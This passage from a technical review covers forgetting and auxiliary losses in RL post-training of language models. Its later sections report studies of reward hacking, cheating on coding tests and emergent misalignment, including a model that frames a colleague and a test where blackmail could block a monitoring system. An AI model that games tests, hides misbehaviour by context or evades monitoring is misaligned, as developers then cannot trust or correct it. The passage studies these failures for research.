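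GRPO caused almost no forgetting in five of the six cases, even when it learned far more than SFT. GRPO often includes a KL penalty, so Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with $\beta = 0$ instead of 0.05. The balance between gains and drops hardly changed, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval, so the penalty can't be the main reason that RL causes less forgetting. REINFORCE's drops were also small, which suggests that GRPO's advantages aren't the reason either, although REINFORCE sometimes gained so little that training disturbed the model less.

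The remaining explanation is the data. SFT on the starting model's own correct answers, which grew stale during training, still caused severe forgetting. When the current model generated new answers at the start of each epoch, it forgot little or nothing and learned the target task about as well as it did with SFT on the larger model's answers.

They explain the result through the two directions of KL divergence. SFT raises the probability of whatever the expert does, which lowers the probability of other behaviour. RL concentrates on good responses that the policy already produces. In their simulation with bell curves, RL reduced forgetting relative to SFT only when the policy already had two peaks, one for old knowledge and one near the new task. RL then moved the second peak and left the first largely intact. With a single peak, RL forgot slightly more than SFT, losing 0.70 of the overlap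 with the old behaviour, compared with 0.64 for SFT. The explanation therefore depends on the policy already having some behaviour close to the new task.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives a related account, linking forgetting to the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. Chen and colleagues found that this link did not always hold in their experiments. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) studies a classifier that outputs a single token. Training this classifier on correct demonstrations can still cause forgetting, because fitting their style shifts the boundary between the classes. RL with exact gradients avoids this if the policy starts with no preference between styles.

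### Whether off-policy data is really to blame

The comparison depends on how well each method was tuned. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated the worst SFT case in the table, Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. SFT then matched GRPO's accuracy on MMLU with essentially no loss elsewhere. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, gentler settings lowered its score on the new task by 1.0 point but preserved 9.3 points on the old ones.

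Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but the model no longer learned the task well enough, even with more epochs. However, that test used the starting model's own answers, and Joshi and colleagues also reduced the batch size, which allows more updates per epoch. Much of the forgetting that earlier work attributed to off-policy data therefore came from overly aggressive training.

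On-policy data still had an advantage on some tasks. Joshi and colleagues compared tuned SFT with self-distillation, a form of on-policy distillation whose teacher is a copy of the model that is given the demonstration. The two performed about equally well on science questions and tool use. On bar-exam questions, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on older abilities, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports that its on-policy distillation method, trained on programming problems, balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO.

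These findings matter for mixed training because the RL and expert-data losses usually share one learning rate. RL learning rates tend to be low, so an expert-data loss inside an RL run should disturb old abilities less than a separate SFT stage at its usual rate. It can still do some harm, as CHORD's decaying schedule did on MMLU-Pro.

### Forgetting on the RL tasks themselves

The experiments above measure damage to performance on other tasks. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found that during RL a model also loses solutions to the kind of problem it is being trained on, even when the set of prompts is fixed. As the policy changes, so do its rollouts and the prompts that give mixed rewards. A solution that becomes rare may stop appearing in the rollouts, and RL then can't reinforce it.

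To separate forgetting from learning, they compare each problem's current success rate with the best it has reached so far. Averaged over problems, this gives

$$\text{net gain} = \text{attained gain} - \text{unrecovered loss}$$

The attained gain is the rise from the starting rate to the best rate, and the unrecovered loss is the fall from the best rate to the current one. With Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, standard RL attained 28.2 points and lost 17.5 of them. The overall accuracy curve would show only the net gain of 10.7. Some of the measured loss could be noise, because the best of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

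Their remedy is to store the policy's correct rollouts and replay a sample of them through an auxiliary SFT loss with $\lambda = 0.1$. The sample favours problems the policy solved less often when it last tried them. On the same model, replay cut the unrecovered loss to 4.5 points and raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, which is less affected by the noise in the best-so-far measure, rose from 68.8% to 75.5%. That share rose in all eight combinations of model and task, while single-attempt accuracy fell in only one, by 0.9 points. Runs with and without replay took the same number of gradient steps, so the replay runs processed more text.

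The largest gain was on cryptarithms, puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Standard RL stopped improving within about 150 steps, when almost no training prompts still produced mixed rewards. It finished at 31.8%, compared with 58.6% for replay.

A KL penalty was less effective on mathematics, partly because it can preserve only the reference model's abilities, not those the policy has learned since. On coding, where the base model could already solve nearly every problem in 64 attempts, the penalty mostly preserved the ability to solve these problems. Replay also kept training stable at learning rates that made standard RL collapse, much as the pretraining mix did for InstructGPT.

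Shen and colleagues also ran SFT on an RL run's successful rollouts, once in their original order and once shuffled. Shuffling reduced the unrecovered loss in all six settings and gave higher final accuracy in four. But shuffling hurt with Yue and colleagues' specialist logs, probably because those logs included failed responses. Most failures would come early in the original order, and shuffling spreads them through the whole run.

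### Which abilities still need protection

InstructGPT's PPO stage trained on-policy with a KL penalty, yet few-shot SQuAD ended 14 points below the SFT model. Chen, Razin and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions and trained them for two epochs on narrow tasks with checkable answers, while InstructGPT used a learned reward to learn a new way of responding to almost any request. The only GRPO result in the table with a clear drop, Llama on IFEval, also came from the target task that most affects how a model responds in general, and the KL penalty made a difference there too. No experiment isolates these factors, but they suggest that a preserving loss is most likely to help in broad RL with learned rewards.

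Joshi and colleagues found that most of the losses from SFT and self-distillation were in code, mathematics, instruction following and safety, where the model has to write a full response. Scores on tests with fixed answer options, such as MMLU, stayed fairly stable, so a developer who monitors only multiple-choice tests could miss most of the damage. Neither the distance the parameters had moved nor the loss on the new task distinguished the runs that forgot catastrophically, but a small set of benchmarks did. Choosing settings by MMLU, MATH and one test of refusals gave the same choices as using the full suite of nine categories.

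If these tests show a loss, the developer has to decide which text to mix in. Random pretraining text preserves the widest range of abilities but also preserves bad habits, as the TruthfulQA scores show. Curated samples avoid some of those habits but preserve only what the curators thought to include. The policy's own past successful responses preserve what it has learned during RL, but only on the RL prompts.

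Another option is to have the current model answer old prompts and then train it on its good answers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* for models that learn a series of tasks through SFT. They credit the benefit mainly to the text being on-policy, but they also report that replaying low-scoring answers was always worse than replaying old training examples. If the model itself generated those low-scoring answers, then using on-policy text wasn't enough, and filtering for quality was essential.

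## Contrastive auxiliary losses and how they are exploited

A contrastive loss trains a model on a comparison instead of a target text. The model scores one thing that should score high and another that should score low, and the loss falls as the gap widens. Developers add such losses to RL to teach properties that the reward doesn't measure, such as basing an answer on the picture that comes with a question. But the gap can widen without the property improving, and in the main case below the model ended up writing unrelated text.

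### A simple contrastive loss and its uses

Call the two scores $s^+$ and $s^-$. A common contrastive loss is

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+e^{s^-/\tau}} = \log\big(1+e^{-(s^+-s^-)/\tau}\big)$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how large a gap counts as large. With $\tau = 1$, equal scores give a loss of 0.69, a gap of 2 gives 0.13 and a gap of 5 gives 0.007. Only the gap matters, so lowering the bad score reduces the loss as much as raising the good one.

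A contrastive loss can replace the RL loss. In *ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026), the policy generates eight rollouts per problem. Those with the highest reward count as good and the rest as bad, and the loss compares each good rollout with all the bad ones. Each rollout's score is mainly the log of the ratio between its probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated it. On Qwen3-4B, ReNCE averaged 63.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 61.8% for DAPO and 60.3% for GRPO. The reported spread covers repeated evaluations, not repeated training, so the lead over DAPO could be due to chance. Because the reward determines which rollouts count as good, the loss has the same objective as RL and does not train a separate property.

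A contrastive score can also serve as a reward. CLIPO (2026) compares the hidden states of successful and failed rollouts and adds the resulting score to the task reward before computing advantages. *Harmony in Diversity* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used CLIPO as a baseline and reported that it scored 0.6 points below GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.1 points above it on an 8-billion-parameter one. *PRPO* (2026) also uses a contrastive measure, to reshape the advantages.

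In the remaining role, the contrastive loss is added to the RL loss with its own weight $\lambda$. Some of these losses need off-policy data. For example, offline direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses, which reintroduces the distribution mismatch discussed earlier. The two methods below use the model's own rollouts. PAPO scores each rollout a second time under a changed input, and MCPO compares segments of different rollouts, some of them generated a few updates earlier.

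### What counts as exploitation

An auxiliary loss is a proxy for a property the developer wants. Exploitation occurs when training improves the loss but not the property. This differs from reward hacking, in which the policy earns reward in a way the developer didn't intend, so the reward rises while answer quality falls. When a model exploits an auxiliary loss, the reward may fall.

Exploiting an auxiliary loss also depends less on chance than exploiting an RL reward. RL can reinforce a hack only after it appears in a rollout. An auxiliary loss is a differentiable function of the parameters, so gradient descent follows the direction that lowers the loss fastest, even if no rollout has contained the hack. The model doesn't have to reason about the loss or represent it. A mild example is the "hacking" that Yan and colleagues saw with expert traces, where probability rose mainly on tokens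 that were already likely.

### PAPO's perception loss

The main case is *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo et al., 2025), which trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model with GRPO and sorted 200 of its errors by hand. In 67% of them, the model had misread the image, for example by attaching a length to the wrong side of a figure. GRPO rewards correct answers but doesn't separately encourage the model to look at the image.

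Their method, PAPO, adds a loss for that purpose. The policy writes its rollouts with the full image as usual. The trainer then blacks out about 60% of the image in random patches and computes how likely the same tokens would have been. Let $p$ be a token's probability with the full image and $m$ its probability with the masked one. The gap is an estimate of the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions:

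$$\hat D = \frac{m}{p} - \log\frac{m}{p} - 1, \qquad L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{GRPO}} - \lambda \hat D$$

GRPO uses the same estimator for its reference penalty, but here training increases the divergence. Wang and colleagues write $\gamma$ for $\lambda$, and their paper prints the ratio as $p/m$ instead of $m/p$, which would make the loss far steeper. For $p = 0.9$ and $m = 0.001$, the inverted formula gives 892 instead of 5.8.

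The table shows average accuracy in per cent over eight benchmarks and a vision-heavy subset of one of them:

| Model and RL algorithm | Without PAPO | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 |
| 3B, GRPO without reference penalty | 50.2 | 53.2 |
| 3B, DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 |
| 7B, GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| 7B, GRPO without reference penalty | 61.3 | 61.5 |
| 7B, DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 |
| 7B, DAPO with entropy penalty | 62.3 | 63.2 |

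On the smaller model, PAPO gained 2 to 3 points in every setting. The case for PAPO is weaker at 7 billion parameters. Its 8-point gain over DAPO came mostly from the DAPO run collapsing late in training, and an entropy penalty alone recovered all but 0.9 points of that gain. Dropping GRPO's reference penalty also removed nearly all of PAPO's advantage. In the plain GRPO comparison, PAPO's average gain was 2.9 points, but it falls to 1.3 without one object-counting test, on which accuracy rose by 16 points.

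Perception did improve. Wang and colleagues repeated their manual count and found 30.5% fewer perception errors. Of 60 questions on which the GRPO model had misread the image, the PAPO model answered 41% correctly and still misread the image in 24%. When they attached an image of random noise to text-only questions, PAPO did about as well as GRPO or slightly better, so it hadn't made the model depend on irrelevant images. PAPO lengthened each training step by 19% on the smaller model and 42% on the larger one.

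### Why the gap can run away

Suppose a token has probability 0.5 with the full image and 0.25 with the masked one, a ratio of 2. Better perception can raise the first probability to 1 at most, for a ratio of 4. Lowering the second to 0.0025 instead gives a ratio of 200, and lowering it further increases the ratio without limit. The policy never generates rollouts with the masked image, so the reward penalises bad predictions there only indirectly, through the parameters they share with the full-image predictions.

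The full-image predictions can go wrong too. To increase $\hat D$, the gradient pushes a sampled token's log-probability by $1 - m/p$. Averaged over fresh rollouts, the pushes on the logits come out as

$$\text{full image: } \lambda(p - m), \qquad \text{masked image: } \lambda(m - p)$$

for every token in the vocabulary. The loss therefore amplifies whatever difference the image already makes, right or wrong. If the model misreads a 5 as an 8, and "8" has probability 0.6 with the full image and 0.2 with the masked one, the push makes "8" still more likely. Only the task reward opposes the mistake. The push also doesn't fade as the predictions move apart, whereas the SFT push shrinks as the target becomes likely.

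Wang and colleagues examined a 7B model that had collapsed at $\lambda = 0.02$. Its answers often started on the problem and then drifted into unrelated words and numbers. A language model judge rated them 18% less relevant than the GRPO model's answers, and the gap varied 8.4 times as much from token to token. The researchers conclude that the model exploited the loss by writing highly unpredictable text.

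### Warning signs and the entropy penalty

Collapse showed in several training curves:

- The perception loss fell sharply.
- The task reward collapsed.
- Entropy rose for both the full-image and the masked predictions.
- A growing share of tokens went past PPO's upper clipping limit.

The fall in the perception loss is ambiguous because the paper uses "Implicit Perception Loss" for the gap that training should widen. If the curve shows the negative of the gap, then the gap grew sharply while the reward fell, which is exploitation. If it shows the gap itself, both objectives failed together and the final collapse was instability. The larger variation between tokens fits exploitation better. Logging the gap and the loss under separate names would avoid this ambiguity.

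Training was sensitive to the loss weight $\lambda$. On the 3B model, accuracy rose from 48.6% at $\lambda = 0.005$ to 49.3% at 0.01 and 49.9% at 0.02, then fell to 34.4% at 0.04. The 7B model was stable at 0.01 but collapsed at 0.02 without further regularisation.

The rise in entropy led Wang and colleagues to penalise the entropy of both sets of predictions, with a coefficient $\omega$ ($\eta$ in the paper). It worked at some settings only:

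| Setting | $\lambda$ | $\omega$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, reference penalty | 0.02 | 0.01 | collapsed late, 59.4% |
| 7B, reference penalty | 0.02 | 0.03 | stable, 61.1% |
| 7B, reference penalty | 0.02 | 0.05 | stable, 61.7% |
| 3B, reference penalty | 0.04 | not given | collapsed |
| 3B and 7B, no reference penalty | 0.01 | 0.03 | stable |
| No reference penalty | 0.02 | not given | collapsed |

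The formulas partly explain this pattern. The paper computes entropy from the log-probabilities of the rollout's tokens, but the printed formula lacks a minus sign, and code that followed it literally would increase entropy. With the correct sign, the penalty on the masked predictions pushes their logits by $\omega(p - m)$, against PAPO's push. The two cancel when $\omega = \lambda$, and a larger $\omega$ pulls the masked predictions towards the full-image ones. This matches the 7B runs, which failed with $\omega$ below $\lambda$ and succeeded with $\omega$ above it.

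Penalising only the masked entropy blocked that route but only delayed the collapse, while penalising only the full-image entropy prevented it. The full-image penalty averages out to zero on fresh rollouts, but once the policy has moved, it pulls the policy back towards the version that generated them, so it probably acts as another limit on drift. A stronger reference penalty also prevented the collapse, with slightly lower accuracy (60.4%, against 61.1% for the full-image penalty and 61.7% for both entropy penalties together).

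### MCPO's comparison of gradients

MCPO, the method of Yu, Luo and colleagues, uses a contrastive loss to help one model learn mathematics, code, science, tool use and safety judgements together. It cuts each rollout into at most 16 segments at points where the policy was uncertain, and considers the gradient $g$ of the RL loss on each segment. For segments $u$ and $v$ from different prompts, the inner product $\kappa_{uv} = \langle g_u, g_v\rangle$ is positive if a small step on one helps the other and negative if they conflict. For each segment, MCPO selects the strongest fifth of its helpful partners, $P$, and of its conflicting partners, $N$, and computes

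$$L_u = -\log\frac{\sum_{v\in P} e^{\kappa_{uv}/\tau}}{\sum_{v\in P\cup N} e^{\kappa_{uv}/\tau}}$$

One loss of this form covers partners from other subjects, with a weight of 0.05, and another covers partners from the same subject, with a weight of 0.0125.

Full gradients for every segment would be too expensive, so MCPO compresses an approximate output-layer gradient into a sketch $z$ of 256 numbers. In a test on 320 cross-subject pairs, the sketches gave the same sign as the full gradients 90.6% of the time. The trainer treats the partner's sketch as a constant and changes only the segment's own, through the model's hidden states. The contrastive gradient is

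$$h = \sum_{u,v} c_{uv}\, J_u^\top z_v$$

where $J_u$ is the derivative of $z_u$ with respect to the parameters. The coefficient $c_{uv}$ is negative for helpful partners and positive for conflicting ones, so a descent step tends to strengthen both relations. MCPO thus encourages conflicting segments to conflict more, whereas methods such as CORD remove conflict.

To first order, $h$ helps the main update when its inner product with the RL gradient is positive, as with any auxiliary loss. The paper also proves that the loss on a given prompt still falls if $h$ is small enough compared with the progress the RL gradient alone would make on that prompt. Both results assume a plain gradient step, not Adam. Yu, Luo and colleagues recommend monitoring the alignment but report no measurements of it, so it is unknown whether the inner product was positive in their runs.

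The benchmark results are fairly strong. Over three training seeds, MCPO raised the average on ten benchmarks by 3.3 to 3.9 points with both GRPO and DAPO and on both model sizes, while results varied between seeds with standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.2. On the 8B model it also beat a set of five DAPO specialists, which averaged 55.5%, although each specialist trained on as many rollouts as the shared model did in total. Control runs on that model tested where the gain came from:

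| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DAPO | 52.7 |
| MCPO, gradient from helpful partners only | 53.7 |
| MCPO, gradient from conflicting partners only | 54.1 |
| MCPO | 56.6 |
| MCPO, scores shuffled among pairs before selection | 49.7 |

The shuffled run kept the same number of partners but assigned them wrongly, and it finished 3 points below DAPO. The gain therefore depends on choosing the right pairs, not just on adding a loss.

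MCPO's loss still has a shortcut. If a segment's hidden states double in length, all its scores double, so the helpful ones rise and the conflicting ones fall. With one helpful partner scored +0.1, one conflicting partner scored −0.1 and the paper's $\tau$ of 0.1, this doubling cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02, although the relations between the segments haven't changed. Dividing the scores by the sketches' lengths would remove the shortcut, but the main runs used raw scores. The accuracy gains suggest that the shortcut did not dominate.

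### How far the remedies help

A bounded loss limits how much a shortcut can reduce the loss. With the simple loss at the start of this section and $\tau = 1$, the gradient that widens the gap has magnitude 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.018 at a gap of 4. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) argues for a bounded substitute for a KL gap, partly because the raw gap gets noisier as responses get longer. Bounding doesn't guarantee stability. ReNCE's loss is bounded, but when Zhang and Stratos included problems that the policy usually solved, training improved at first and then diverged, and the average fell from 63.0% to 58.9%. MCPO's loss is also bounded, but its shortcut remains.

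Stopping gradients through the weaker side prevents the loss from directly making it worse. *LangForce* (2026) trains robot controllers with a loss that compares how well the model predicts an instruction with and without information about the action. It holds the prediction without action information constant so that training can't widen the gap by damaging the model's language ability. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) does the same with masked-image predictions. But both sides normally share parameters, so the side without gradients still changes between steps. *AC-JEPA* (2026), which translates images of molecules into text, makes this point and relies on a separate regulariser to prevent collapse. In PAPO, stopping the gradient through the masked side would also leave the full-image push of $\lambda(p-m)$ unchanged.

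A better comparison makes the shortcut harder to find. PAPO collapsed faster with a black image than with partial masking, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the loss then encourages attention to an image regardless of its content. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) instead keeps the image and blocks the text from attending to it. This method scored 86.9% on a test for hallucinated objects, against 84.7% with a black image, and the paper attributes the lower score to unfamiliar input. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) also blocks attention. Even a well-chosen comparison measures only the influence of the image, so *PRPO* also measures whether predictions shift when the pixels change imperceptibly, which would show that they are brittle.

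Held-out measurement can reveal exploitation in time to return to an earlier checkpoint, but it can't prevent it. It has to measure the property directly, as the manual count of perception errors did, and a broad average may hide the damage. The 7B run that collapsed with $\omega = 0.01$ still averaged 0.6 points more than GRPO, because it scored 92.5% on counting, higher than any of the stable 7B GRPO-based runs in the same comparison. On the other eight tests, it averaged 1.7 points less than GRPO.

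## Auxiliary supervision that does not carry over to the RL tasks

An auxiliary loss may not change the model's behaviour on the RL tasks, even if the model never exploits the loss. The gradient of the loss may be too weak to move the policy, or RL may later overwrite what the loss taught. The learning may also be prompt-dependent, meaning that the model learns the behaviour only for prompts that resemble the auxiliary data.

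### Telling the causes apart

The auxiliary loss alone can't distinguish these cases, because it covers only the auxiliary prompts. A better test is to sample responses at several checkpoints on two sets of held-out prompts, one resembling the auxiliary data and one from the RL tasks, and count how often the taught behaviour appears:

| Cause | Prompts like the auxiliary data | Prompts from the RL tasks |
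|---|---|---|
| Weak gradient | never appears | never appears |
| Overwriting by RL | appears, then fades | appears, then fades |
| Prompt-dependent learning | appears and stays | never appears |

A weak gradient is the easiest cause to confirm, because raising λ should make the behaviour appear. A weak gradient may explain why CHORD's smallest fixed weight gave no significant gain over pure RL.

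Mixed training complicates the test because the auxiliary loss stays active throughout. That loss can keep restoring the behaviour on the auxiliary prompts while RL erases it on the RL tasks. The final checkpoint then looks the same as it would under prompt-dependent learning, and only earlier checkpoints show that the behaviour once carried over to the RL tasks.

### When RL overwrites a taught behaviour

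Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, measured overwriting directly. They taught a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to use two tools, one that zooms into an image and one that runs code. Three copies of the model learned from 2,000 examples each, which differed in how many tool calls a tool-using example contained. Each copy then had 32 steps of GRPO with a reward for correct final answers only. SFT came entirely before RL. The figures are percentages over five benchmarks:

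| Tool calls per example | Tool use after SFT | Tool use after RL | Accuracy after SFT, tools on | Accuracy after SFT, tools off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7 | 75.0 | 59.3 | 59.7 |
| 2 or 3 | 58.5 | 20.8 | 47.4 | 62.1 |
| 4 or more | 50.6 | 5.4 | 43.5 | 63.5 |

RL removed tool use where the tools were hurting accuracy. Hu and colleagues explain this with an idealised model of a single prompt, in which a rollout's probability grows in proportion to its reward minus the average reward. Let $I$ be the chance that a rollout uses a tool, $C$ the success rate of rollouts that do, and $D$ the success rate of those that don't. Then

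$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

The same equation applies to any behaviour that a rollout either shows or doesn't. RL strengthens the behaviour if it is correlated with success, weakens it if it is correlated with failure, and leaves it unchanged if it makes no difference. When tampering with a test file is the only way to pass, a model that refuses to tamper loses the reward, so RL will tend to remove the refusal.

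A supervised loss on the same prompt changes the outcome. If every demonstration shows the behaviour, the idealised model gains a second term:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D) + \lambda(1-I)$$

Suppose the behaviour lowers the success rate by a fixed amount $\Delta = D - C$. If $\lambda$ is at least $\Delta$, the behaviour ends up in every rollout. Otherwise it settles at a rate of $\lambda/\Delta$, so with $\Delta = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ it appears in a quarter of rollouts. These values of $\lambda$ apply to the idealised model and aren't recommended settings. Mixing can therefore preserve a behaviour that RL alone would erase, but the extra term applies only to prompts with demonstrations. On every other RL prompt, preservation depends on the parameters that the prompts share, which this model leaves out.

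RL can also amplify what SFT taught instead of overwriting it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model learned reward hacking from its SFT data, and the hacking grew severe under RL and spread to new domains. The equation predicts this because hacking raises the reward.

### One behaviour for chat, another for code

Suppose a developer runs RL on coding tasks with tests that a model can cheat, and adds an SFT loss on chats in which an assistant behaves honestly. A policy can minimise both losses by being honest in chat and cheating in code, because the auxiliary examples include no code and the rewarded rollouts include no ordinary chats.

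The gradients need not conflict either. To see why, reduce the model to one adjustable layer with weights $w$. Fixed vectors $h_{\text{chat}}$ and $h_{\text{code}}$ represent the two kinds of prompt, and the probability of honest behaviour is a logistic function of $w \cdot h$. Call that probability $p$ in chat and $q$ in code, and let cheating on a coding task earn a reward of 1 and honesty 0. Then

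$$\nabla L_{\text{aux}} = -(1-p)\,h_{\text{chat}}, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{RL}} = q(1-q)\,h_{\text{code}}$$

$$\langle \nabla L_{\text{aux}}, \nabla L_{\text{RL}}\rangle = -(1-p)\,q(1-q)\,\langle h_{\text{chat}}, h_{\text{code}}\rangle$$

A gradient step on the chat examples also changes the honesty score for code, by an amount proportional to the same overlap, $\langle h_{\text{chat}}, h_{\text{code}}\rangle$. If the overlap is zero, the gradients never conflict, but the chat examples also don't affect the coding behaviour, so the absence of conflict is a sign that the supervision isn't transferring.

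If the overlap is positive, the chat examples initially make the model more honest in code, and the gradients conflict. But as long as the two vectors aren't parallel, some setting of $w$ still gives honesty in chat and cheating in code. As training approaches that setting, $1-p$ and $q$ both shrink towards zero, and so does the inner product. A conflict that fades during training may therefore mean that the model has learned to separate the two contexts. Because RL can't reinforce behavior that the policy never samples, the chat examples could prevent this separation if they made cheating so rare that it stopped appearing in rollouts.

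A low auxiliary loss and an absence of conflict are therefore weak evidence that the auxiliary supervision carries over to the RL tasks. Projection methods such as CORD don't help here because there is no conflict to remove.

Real models do confine what they learn to particular kinds of prompt. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions that put the final answer in a box. On other kinds of question, the model boxed its answers only 10.3% of the time. When each training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. An irrelevant sentence in the same place raised it to 62.5%, so stating the rule doesn't fully explain the increase, and they can't explain why the irrelevant sentence had this effect. These runs used SFT alone,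 without RL.

### Chat safety training and agentic tasks

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) provides the best-known evidence from RL of emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training task to unrelated situations. In its experiments, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned on other tasks too.

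*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic then gave these models safety training on chat-like prompts, misalignment disappeared on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic ones, where the model acts through tools. This is the pattern in the thought experiment, but the training set-up was different. The safety training came after the models had learned to hack, and it used RL from human feedback rather than a supervised loss mixed into the coding runs.

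*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more diverse, and inoculation prompting. An inoculation prompt tells the model during RL that hacking is acceptable for this task. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation prompting cut misalignment by 75 to 90%. One explanation is that it uses prompt-dependence by making the model associate hacking with a prompt that the developer leaves out at deployment.

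That association can lead to misaligned answers if the prompt is used again after training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers with an inoculation prompt. When they tested the model with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's.

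Their main experiments test whether ordinary chat data can neutralise harmful data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, together with helpful and harmless chats, then asked it general questions. In half the tests, a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which made the question look more like the coding data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers in per cent:

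| Training | Plain questions | With the coding-style prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chats | near 0 | 0.41 |

Even with 80% benign data, the mixture mostly hid the misalignment on plain questions. Chat training afterwards removed nearly all of it under both kinds of prompt. The mixture more closely resembles an auxiliary loss during RL with a flawed reward, because the harmful signal continues to the end of training. But these experiments did not use RL. The insecure code was a fixed dataset, whereas a reward is applied to the model's own rollouts.

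The cue can also be a topic. After GPT-4o was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, it gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its replies to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

It is also uncertain how often reward hacking causes broad misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Most of their set-ups produced reward hacking, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model tried to frame a colleague for misconduct in 65% of agentic trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of general chat questions. Other models showed much smaller effects. The 70% figure from Anthropic's models may not apply to others.

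### Beliefs taught before RL

Inoculation prompting changes the prompts used in RL. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether supervised training before RL could have the same effect. They generated about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that portray reward hacking as a legitimate way to find flaws in training environments. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on an equal mix of these documents and ordinary pretraining text. They finished this training before running GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that hacking was the natural way to earn reward.

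By most measures the model had absorbed the idea. It defended reward hacking when asked directly, under hostile prompts and in debates, and it approved more of its own hacked solutions. But after RL it was more misaligned than models that weren't trained on the documents. Its four RL runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combination of ten measures, while five runs without the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. With an inoculation prompt during RL, the original model hacked just as much but scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

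Some of the gap existed before RL, because the documents alone raised misalignment on one test, where the model can use blackmail to block a new monitoring system. Removing that test didn't change the conclusion.

A control experiment shows that such documents can influence what a model learns from RL. Jose and Stastny wrote 19,000 documents that link reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, a connection the original model didn't have. After RL, the model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons more often. Reward hacking without the documents did not have this effect. They conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one, such as the link between hacking and bad character that a model presumably learns in pretraining. They tested only one model in one RL environment, with a lightweight form of fine-tuning, so they can't rule out that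 a larger intervention would work.

This is more troubling than plain prompt-dependence because the model approved of hacking even when it judged its own coding solutions. Asking it about the RL task would therefore also have given the wrong answer. Only measuring its behaviour after RL revealed the problem.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reported that training on documents about well-behaved AI systems improves a model's behaviour, and that the improvement survives later SFT and preference training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found a weaker effect. OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 such documents, then applied SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training. It trained a second model on documents about badly behaved AI systems, and a third on neither set of documents.

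The behaviour described in the documents stopped affecting scores when the tests were far enough from the training text. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked as expected. On chat evaluations, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On agentic tasks, the three models' averages were statistically indistinguishable.

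### Evidence that supervised training lasts

Google DeepMind reports contrary evidence in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026). Its researchers applied only the SFT stage to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the finished ones on alignment dilemmas, harmful and harmless requests, real user prompts and a coding environment that allows cheating. The researchers conclude that pretraining and SFT account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour, and they don't extend the claim to other model families.

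The rest of Gemini's training left these measures mostly unchanged, but the comparison doesn't show that the effects of SFT would persist under a reward that favours the opposite behaviour. RL may have neither rewarded nor penalised these properties, or it may have included safety rewards that helped maintain them. The lasting effects of SFT can also be hard to control. In a follow-up post, the same Google DeepMind team reports that removing bad examples from the SFT data often fails to remove the corresponding trait.

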